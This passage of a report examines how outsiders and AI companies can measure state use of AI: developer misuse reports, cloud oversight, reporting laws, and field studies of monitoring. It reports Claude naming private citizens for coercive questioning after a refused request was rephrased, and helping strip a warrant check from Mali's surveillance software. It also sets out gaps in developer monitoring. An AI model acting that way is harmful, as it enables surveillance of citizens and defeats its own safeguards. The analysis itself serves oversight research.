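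Local staff face risks too. Chen and colleagues, who sent requests to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments, thanked their research team without naming its members. Foreign researchers can usually go home after publication, while interviewers and translators may have to live under the government they helped to study. They need to know about this risk before they agree to take part, and the project should be able to stop without requiring them to explain why.

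### Systems that outsiders can't reach

All four methods need some contact with the system, and a secret watchlist offers very little. People on it may not know they are listed, so researchers can't survey them about it. A matched test would mean making an invented person, or a real volunteer, look suspicious to the police. The software stays on government servers, where outsiders can't inspect it, and volunteers have no letters to donate.

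When a watchlist has visible effects, researchers could ask a random sample of travellers how often border officers have questioned them. If one ethnic group reported being questioned five times as often as others, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment, but it would not show whether the list, an officer's prejudice or a written policy was responsible, or how many people on the list belonged there.

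The same difficulty arises when an office uses a program only to choose whom to investigate. A survey can count the inspections people notice, but it can't recover the scores behind them or identify the people whom inspectors checked without a visit.

Military systems are even harder to measure from outside. Investigators can use satellite images, videos and lists of the dead to establish that a strike hit a family home. They usually can't tell whether a program chose the target, whether an officer checked it, or what the program got wrong. The survivors don't know either, and interviewing them may endanger both them and the interviewers. Outsiders know about Lavender's reported error rate because intelligence officers talked to journalists.

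## What AI developers and cloud companies can see from abroad

A ministry that bars outsiders from inspecting its AI systems may still rent them from a foreign company. When an official types a question into a chatbot run by a California company, the company can keep a record that the official's government usually can't seize or delete. Several companies search such records for misuse and publish some of what they find. They have exposed state surveillance that local reporters would have struggled to document, but they can rarely tell whether an official's ordinary decision was right.

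### What the records contain

Suppose the housing office replaces its program with a language model that a foreign developer runs. For each application, the office sends the developer a prompt containing the family's details and land register entries, and the model returns a recommendation. The developer also knows who pays for the account and how often the office uses it. A cloud company that only rents storage and computing power to the office knows much less.

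| | Developer running the model | Cloud company renting out servers |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Yes | Yes |
| Volume of use | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and answers | Usually, for as long as it keeps logs | Sometimes, but contracts often bar staff from looking |
| Complaints about bad answers | If users send them | Rarely |
| The decision the family received | Only if the office mentions it | No |
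| Whether the decision was right | No | No |

If the model recommends refusing a family because a man with the father's name owns two flats, the developer can't tell that he is a different man, or whether the clerk followed the recommendation. It could compare recommendations for common and rare surnames, but it mostly monitors for users who break its rules, for example by spying or committing fraud. The developer would probably not notice an office that refuses the wrong families by mistake.

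Most users would not want a developer's staff to read their conversations, so one compromise is a privacy-preserving summary. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a minimum size. Staff see only topics and totals, such as 40,000 conversations about housing applications.

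The minimum group size protects individuals but hides rare uses. If the minimum is 1,000 conversations a month and the housing office sends 600, the office's requests disappear from the summary unless other users make similar ones. A lone account building a surveillance system also disappears, and a company has to find it with a more targeted search. The protection is also imperfect, as Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that identify people in data with the names removed.

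### State and criminal misuse that developers found

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The automated tools work much like an agency's review of its own logs and miss things for the same reasons.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used the company's model Claude to write software for Mali's state intelligence service. The resulting platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the software that writes the dossiers.

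An outsider could hardly have learned about the warrant check by testing the system or interviewing the people it monitors. Anthropic could see it because the consultant had asked for the change in writing. But the finished platform uses other models and runs on the government's own computers, so Anthropic can't tell from its records whose dossiers the agency has requested.

The same report describes 16 accounts used by two Iranian security units. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It also used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In China, a user whom Anthropic linked to the police asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but when the user rephrased the request, Claude named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning. The user of another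 Chinese account got what they wanted over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic's records exposed these operations, but its safeguards had already failed to prevent some of the harm.

Anthropic stopped the surveillance operations between January and July 2026 and published its account in September. That was faster than the Xinjiang bulletin, which became public after 29 months. But the comparison favors Anthropic because it counts from when the company acted, not from when the spying began.

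One careless user can reveal an operation that mostly runs elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. One draft mentioned 300 operators in one province. In October 2025 the same user had asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked for help editing a progress report on that campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

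Such a user may exaggerate to impress superiors, so OpenAI looked for traces online. It found a hashtag from the progress report on several websites, with posts dating from late October. The user had also described a fake obituary of a dissident, and OpenAI found that one had spread in 2023. These matches make the account much more believable, but OpenAI could not check its claims about offline events, such as officers putting up posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

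Criminals leave similar records. OpenAI also banned accounts, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and likely defrauded hundreds of them a month. A few of the users asked for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". The estimates of victims and income come mainly from what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

The companies publish few totals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had stopped and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A network can include many accounts, so the two figures don't show which company has more misuse.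 Neither figure includes misuse the companies missed.

Many prompts are also ambiguous. A request to translate a text or fix some code can be innocent or part of an attack, and OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into this "gray zone". One user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked for help writing a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people. OpenAI banned the user but could not confirm whether anyone had built the tool.

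### Cases that outsiders found first

Microsoft had records of how the Israeli military used its cloud service, Azure, but did not recognise the problem until reporters described it. In May 2025, after employees and the press raised concerns, the company interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents with the help of an outside firm. Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) said the company had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service, and that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

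On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review and, 50 days after the article, announced that it had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, identified the customer as Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, and wrote that its system collected millions of calls a day.

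Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open the customer's files. These records supported parts of The Guardian's article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" under its privacy commitments.

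Microsoft presumably had some of those storage figures in May. But a large storage bill could just as easily be for backups or satellite images, and without opening the files, Microsoft needed someone to tell it what to look for. By the time it acted, the unit had reportedly moved the data to Amazon's cloud, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. Amazon would then have to discover what the data was being used for, under similar confidentiality rules.

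Chatbot developers can read much more than Microsoft allowed itself to, yet outsiders have sometimes been the first to tell the public about chatbot misuse too. In July 2026 the researcher Antonia Juelich published a field study of how the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram used chatbots. The study drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members named products from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Juelich said the study was possible only because of nearly a decade of work on the subject, and still took a lot of trust-building (MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)).

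According to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, the three companies responded that their rules forbid such use or that their models are designed to reject dangerous requests. Any of them may have banned some of these users earlier without announcing it. A single developer would have seen only the conversations with its own product, while the former members could describe how they used several.

Developers and outsiders can also confirm each other's findings. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked it to a company called S2T. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T surveillance product in 2023 from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic caught the new system at the pilot stage and found that its functions closely matched those in the brochure.

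### Why so much stays out of view

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers, so its developer receives no prompts. The Malian government runs its platform on local models, and the Chinese operation that OpenAI described appears to have relied mainly on locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had switched to open models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them (Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026)). None of the surveillance operations had used Anthropic's most powerful models, which suggests that weaker ones are good enough for much of this work.

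When a developer bans an account, it can therefore lose sight of an operation that is still running. The company could let a suspect keep using the account for a while to learn more, but it would meanwhile be helping to build the surveillance system.

Monitoring is probably also weaker in less-used languages. The filters that flag conversations are often language models, so they may share the weakness in African languages that Iradukunda described. If a filter caught 90 of 100 abusive requests in English but only 45 of 100 in Hausa, the company would count half as much abuse in Hausa even though the true numbers were equal.

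Money and politics influence what companies look for and publish. Most accounts in these cases belonged to individuals or small groups, whose fees matter far less to a developer than a contract with a whole ministry. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is entirely about two groups of accounts that posted against American data centres and tariffs. Related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Most of the posts drew little or no response, so the threat to OpenAI's own industry may have influenced the choice of subject. However, Anthropic has linked a covert influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, so the companies do not report only on America's rivals.

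A developer's home government can exert pressure too. The US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on limits to the use of Claude. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* names the two uses it would not accept, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company supported all other lawful national security uses. Its surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it would not have protected people in other countries from American surveillance.

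### Whether the law requires a report

Anthropic published the Mali case voluntarily. The main reporting laws would probably not have required even a confidential report. The table is based on descriptions by Mengesha and colleagues and by Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | Does harm outside the jurisdiction count? | Must individual reports be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and operators | Mostly not | No |
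| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Deaths and serious injuries may count | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | It can, if it is severe enough | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | As in California | No |

The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require incidents to be reported to an authority in the member state where they happened, so there is no such authority for an incident at a housing office outside the EU. The reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models does not depend on where the incident happened. Its definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health, so a death in Nigeria could qualify. But a violation of fundamental rights counts only if it breaches EU law, which probably excludes a Malian agency's warrantless monitoring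 of Malians.

SB 53 requires certain incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents are the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The definition, which New York has also adopted, doesn't limit where victims must live, but it doesn't cover a surveillance platform or thousands of wrongful denials.

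Wei and Heim include China on this list because a 2023 regulation requires AI services to report "illegal content" to the government, but Mengesha and colleagues leave it out. Such a requirement can work against users. Where criticising officials is illegal, a company has to report users who do so, rather than failures of its AI system.

### Should foreign companies watch other countries' citizens?

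To find one consultant in Mali, a developer has to automatically scan millions of other people's conversations. Many of them live abroad and have no say in the laws that govern the company. They may have told the chatbot about an illness or their political views. A company that looks for abuse by governments could therefore end up monitoring those governments' citizens too.

Companies can also report users by mistake. The American Prospect criticised Anthropic for reporting a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper that he had not been serious. Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, so they could not judge how serious the threat was. In a country where police torture suspects, a mistaken report could do far more damage. Companies can cut off a whole agency,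 too. Lawfare compared Microsoft's action to a "kill switch" and argued that such power brings new responsibilities.

One reply is that the companies store these conversations anyway, so refusing to search them for abuse would not make users' data private. For that, the companies would have to keep fewer records, which in the Malian case might have hidden the platform from everyone outside the government.

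Another proposal is to monitor institutions more closely than individuals, since a ministry has a weaker claim to privacy than a citizen. This would suit the housing office, which would have an official account, but it would have missed the Malian consultant, who worked for the intelligence service through a single subscription.

Companies could also make more use of records that contain no conversations, as Microsoft did. This method protects privacy well, but in the Israeli case it worked only after reporters had supplied the lead.

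The most practical safeguard may be to restrict what a company does after it finds something. It could publish how an operation worked without identifying ordinary users, let banned customers appeal, and refuse to give names to a government that might punish people for what they wrote. An independent body could check that the company followed these rules. Anthropic currently says it shares what it learns with governments "when relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

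## Whether automatic measurement survives pressure to report good numbers

There is little direct evidence on whether AI monitoring stays accurate where officials stand to lose from honest results. Economists have studied other kinds of measurement under similar pressure, in air pollution, factory inspection, farm payments and village health care. The most informative of these studies compared what local people reported with a second source they did not control.

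### Taking the readings out of officials' hands

China's central government judges city leaders partly by their cities' air quality. For years the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and passed them on, and nobody validated them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official figures and made people doubt them. Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the cities' stations to a network that sends their readings to the capital in real time and publishes them every hour. The network also raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations conflict.

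In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) tested the old numbers by comparing readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched to the new system. The air should not change overnight, and the instruments for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same. Yet reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from US consulates showed no jump.

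Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have timed the switch for a clean season to hide the change. But Greenstone and colleagues found an even larger jump, 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself. The pattern across pollutants also points to deliberate underreporting. The index that Beijing used to judge cities depended on PM10 more than 90 percent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which mattered much less for the index, rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

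The researchers could test 74 cities individually and found a statistically clear jump in 33 of them, most often in poorer and more polluted cities. The 49 cities they could not test individually had published no PM10 data for more than two months before they switched, in some cases because they were installing and testing equipment. That gap makes it hard to tell how those cities had been reporting before.

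Once cities could no longer easily change the numbers, many cleaned the air around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, used satellite data to measure pollution in places with and without monitors. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 percent lower than in unmonitored areas, while the effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust suppression. Signs of industrial activity became 10.1 percent less likely near monitors, and the air there became more humid, which would fit with officials spraying water. The gap was wider in cities that had manipulated their data before and in cities whose leaders had better prospects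 of promotion.

A housing office could do the same if it knew which cases outsiders would check. Suppose each of ten districts has 1,000 wrongful denials a year, and reviewers always visit the same district. If the office halves wrongful denials there and changes nothing elsewhere, the reviewers report a fall of 50 percent, while the total across all ten districts falls by only 5 percent, from 10,000 to 9,500. Reviewers can prevent this by drawing a new sample from all districts after the decisions have gone out.

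### Changing who pays the inspector

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit by an outside firm. An auditor caught cheating could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably took no measurements at all.

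Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
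- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For comparison, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old rules. Under those rules, auditors had reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Most of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

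| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

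Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. That fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for plants far above the limit. It had cut off one or the other at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

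The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit altogether, and roughly three in ten plants filed no report under either set of rules.

### Asking people whether the money arrived

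In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out cheques worth about $900 million to 5.7 million farmers, who were meant to have the money before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers managed the distribution. The state government couldn't quickly tell which officers were doing it well, because officers might overstate their own performance in reports and few people use complaint lines.

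In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) worked with the government to test a simple check on about a quarter of the state's 498 officers, chosen at random. The state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers by video link that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers and report the answers to them and their superiors. The call centre reached 22,127 farmers within two weeks. The researchers measured the effect with bank records of every cashed cheque, which the officers could not influence.

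In areas without the calls, 17 percent of farmers never cashed a cheque. The calls lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points, a 7.8 percent drop in the number of unpaid farmers. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached a farmer. About 40 percent of farmers had no listed phone number, but the researchers found no sign that officers neglected these farmers. The officers received their results only after they had delivered nearly 95 percent of the cheques, so the expectation of being measured must have changed their behaviour.

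The farmers' answers agreed with the bank records in 88.6 percent of cases. Muralidharan and colleagues consider that good enough to decide which officers need prompting, but not to punish anyone after a single round. Chance can also move an officer's result by about 7 percentage points in either direction, given 100 calls and a true payment rate of 83 percent, so a ranking would misplace many officers.

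The same state used Samagra Vedika to cancel ration cards. In the farm scheme, the government had promised the money and wanted people to get it. A call centre could just as cheaply have phoned families whose ration cards had been cancelled, but each confirmed mistake would have contradicted the government's claim that those cards were fraudulent. Muralidharan and colleagues write that such measurement should improve government only when there is political interest in improving it.

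### Public complaints and village meetings

A regulator may know that a factory breaks the rules and still do nothing. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues report a nationwide experiment in China that tested whether citizens could change that. When a firm violated pollution standards, citizens appealed to the regulator publicly on social media, appealed privately, or made no appeal. Public appeals substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones had a much smaller effect.

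Visibility seems to explain much of the difference. When a post had more likes and shares, regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply in writing and 65 percent more likely to inspect the site, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* The researchers also varied across prefectures the share of firms that received appeals, to test whether regulators were neglecting the other firms. Pollution at those other firms did not rise.

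The 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement* notes that the appeals went through government-approved channels. They also concerned a problem that Beijing wanted to solve. Buntaine and colleagues think regulators responded partly because they feared public unrest, but the same fear could lead officials to delete a post about a police program. The experiment also started from known violations, while a family in a housing case has no reading to post, only its belief that the office made a mistake.

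Outsiders who try to organise citizens as monitors have had mixed results. The economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson made the idea famous with a trial in Uganda that began in 2004. Villagers received a report card on their health clinic, met to discuss it and agreed on improvements with the staff. Afterwards more people used the clinics, and fewer young children died. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira later reproduced the original results in *Power to the people?*.

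A larger Ugandan trial ten years later copied the method as closely as possible and found much smaller effects. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) covered 187 health centres and 7,288 households. After 20 months, the quality of treatment had improved by 0.07 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Clinics ran out of important medicines less often, for example. But villagers did not monitor or press the staff any more than before, they did not use the clinics more, and neither health nor child mortality improved.

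Initial child mortality may explain part of the difference. Raffler and colleagues compared six such trials and found that deaths fell only in the two places with the highest child mortality, Uganda in 2004 and Sierra Leone in 2012. Six trials are too few to confirm this explanation.

The villagers' position is a better guide to what would happen with a housing office. They could not discipline a nurse, and when medicine was missing they couldn't tell whether the nurse had stolen it or it had never arrived from the capital. Families who met to discuss refused claims would have the same trouble telling whether the program, the clerk or the budget was at fault. The Ugandan meetings had nearly twice the effect on treatment quality where local government officials, who could punish staff, attended. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have been drawn to clinics that were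 improving anyway.

### What made measurement work

In the clearest successes, a superior wanted accurate figures and could punish poor performance: the central government in China, the regulator in Gujarat and the state government in Telangana. The researchers needed official permission for the trials in Gujarat and Telangana, and a government that wanted to avoid bad news would probably have refused it. The evidence therefore comes mostly from places where someone senior was willing to receive accurate figures, and we can infer little from it about places where nobody is.

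The other helpful features concern design, and an outside body could copy them for an AI system.

| Feature | Where it appeared | Equivalent for the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Gujarat's auditors and back-checks | A lottery picks the cases and the reviewers |
| Payment that the audited body doesn't control | Gujarat's central fund | The national audit office pays the reviewers |
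| Back-checks | Repeated readings in Gujarat | A second team decides a fifth of the reviewed cases again |
| Data sent directly to someone else | China's stations, Telangana's calls | The program copies each decision to an outside body as it is made |

These features depend on one another. If the office could choose its reviewers, back-checks alone would do little, because a reviewer known to be lenient would still get the most work. If the fee were too low to cover a phone call to the family, even a randomly assigned reviewer would be tempted to copy the old decision. Duflo and colleagues make the same argument about factory audits.

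### Records that reveal later changes

An air monitor sends its reading away within the hour, but a housing office may keep the log of its program's decisions on its own computers for years. If a family sues, a manager could change the log. A *hash chain* makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and in a chain each hash also depends on the one before it.

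Suppose the program logs fraud scores of 82, 35 and 77 for three families. A toy rule starts with a fingerprint of 0, then makes each new one by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the new score and keeping the last two digits. The last column shows the fingerprints if someone later changes the first score from 82 to 62.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
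|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 0 × 7 + 82 = 82 | 82 | 62 |
| 2 | 35 | 82 × 7 + 35 = 609 | 09 | 69 |
| 3 | 77 | 9 × 7 + 77 = 140 | 40 | 60 |

The office refuses anyone with a score above 70, and the manager wants the log to show that the program didn't cause the first refusal. If the manager changes only the score, it no longer matches its fingerprint. If the manager also recalculates the whole chain, the log looks consistent again but ends in 60. An outside body that received the number 40 on the day of the third decision can then prove that somebody altered the log.

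The toy rule is easy to cheat. The manager could get back to 40 by also changing the third score to 57, since 69 × 7 + 57 = 540. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second log with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint also doesn't reveal the log, provided each entry includes a secret random number. Without that number, somebody could try likely scores until one matched.

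A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the program wrongly logs that the father owns two flats, the chain can only prove that nobody has changed the entry since. It also can't reveal decisions that were never logged, such as one a clerk made by phone. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the number of entries with the number of letters the office posted. Changes made before the fingerprint leaves the building also go undetected, so the office should send fingerprints every hour rather than every month.

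Website certificates are a working example of how to catch false entries. Browsers rely on these digital certificates to confirm that a site is genuine. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google, which somebody used to spy on internet users in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built from hashes, and major browsers now reject most certificates that are missing from them. The logs accept false certificates as well as real ones, but a website's owner can search them and notice a certificate it never ordered. Families in the housing program are similarly placed to notice false entries about themselves.

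### Notices, outside copies and automatic publication

The refusal letter could tell the family that a program scored its claim and list the facts it relied on. The father would then see at once that the letter wrongly lists him as owning two flats. A 2016 French law already requires public bodies to say in an individual decision when an algorithm contributed to it. The letter could also carry a receipt number so that the family's lawyer could check that the outside copy of the log contains the same score. Some families won't reply even if the notice is wrong, so an outside body would still need to phone a sample of them.

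Someone also has to keep the outside copy. A fingerprint can prove that a log once existed, but it can't restore one that the office has deleted. Full copies can, but they contain every applicant's finances. One compromise is to send the fingerprints, which reveal nothing private, to several organisations in different countries and to store encrypted copies of the log with the national audit office. A court could hold the key. If the government controls both the court and the audit office, the fingerprints abroad can still show that somebody changed or destroyed the records, though not what they contained.

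China's air quality data are harder to suppress because the hourly readings appear on national, provincial and city websites and in many apps. A housing office could likewise publish its weekly totals automatically, without a manager's approval. A missing week would then be noticeable, whereas nobody can tell whether an office that publishes by hand is late or hiding something. In small districts, the totals would have to cover a longer period so that neighbours couldn't identify a family from them.

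Publishing totals encourages the same evasion as the monitors did. Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications in a week and refuses 80. Once the refusal rate becomes public, staff label 30 of those cases "incomplete" instead. The published rate falls from 8 to 5 percent even though no family is better off. The office should have to publish a count for every outcome, including withdrawn and incomplete applications, so that the counts add up to the total received.

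### Conditions set by lenders and donors

Where no minister wants accurate numbers, a lender might demand them instead. The World Bank, for example, could make its funding for Jordan's Takaful programme conditional on a decision log, notices to applicants and regular reviews by people the borrower doesn't choose. An existing type of loan would allow this. Since 2012 the Bank has offered Program-for-Results loans, which release money as the borrower achieves agreed results and require a procedure for verifying those results.

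If the lender paid for a low rate of wrongful denials, the office would have the same reason to hide errors that Chinese cities had to hide pollution. Paying for completed reviews, with a bonus when the results agree with back-checks, would reward accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did. The lender could also insist on choosing the back-checkers.

Such conditions have narrow reach. A government with oil money may not need the loan, and one that does may find a less demanding lender. Lenders rarely pay for police databases. The obligation may end with the last instalment, unless the program's own contract requires logging to continue. The lender's staff may also prefer good news, because a suspended project can reflect badly on those who approved it.

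### Why a wrongful denial is harder to measure than smoke

Two instruments measuring pollution from the same chimney should show about the same number, and nobody has to interpret a law to read them. But a reviewer deciding whether a denial was wrongful has to establish the facts and then apply the rules to them. Some facts are nearly as certain as a pollution reading. For example, a land register search with the right birth date can settle whether the father owns two flats. However, two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a grandmother who sleeps at the family's home four nights a week belongs to the household.

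When reviewers disagree about which decisions were wrong, an office under pressure has some room to choose the error rate it reports. Suppose reviewers re-examine 400 denials and find 30 clear errors and 20 cases on which they can't agree. The error rate is 7.5 percent if the office counts none of the disputed cases as errors and 12.5 percent if it counts them all. Publishing both figures removes most of the temptation to choose the lower one.

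An outside body could also automate the checks that need no judgment, such as whether the refusal letter arrived, whether an approved payment reached the bank, whether the clerk opened the family's proof of income, and whether the birth date in the land register matched. The calls in Telangana worked partly because the questions were this simple. But a clerk who knows that the system logs opened documents can open each one for a second, so these checks can supplement random re-review but not replace it.

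Rewarding reviewers for accuracy is also harder when there is no instrument to compare them with. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a superior secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For housing claims, lawyers could invent applications, agree on the right answers in advance and mix the applications with real files. A reviewer who gets 18 of 20 invented files right is probably more reliable than one who gets 11. The invented files have to look ordinary, and they mostly test clear cases, since the lawyers must agree on the answers.

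A government can also change what counts as an error. If a chimney emits 180 milligrams per cubic metre and the legal limit rises from 150 to 200, the plant becomes compliant, but the reading of 180 remains visible. By contrast, when a government narrows the rules on housing allowances, refused families who would have qualified under the old rules no longer count as wrongful denials. A log of each family's income, rent and size would preserve something like the chimney reading, because outsiders could apply the old rules to it and count the families who lost out.

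Satellites gave researchers pollution data for China that no mayor could alter. For a welfare program, the closest substitute is a household survey, which a government can block. Officials' interests also differ, because they breathe the polluted air themselves, while wrongful denials of benefits affect people with little influence. None of these field studies measured how often a government withheld payments it was glad not to make.
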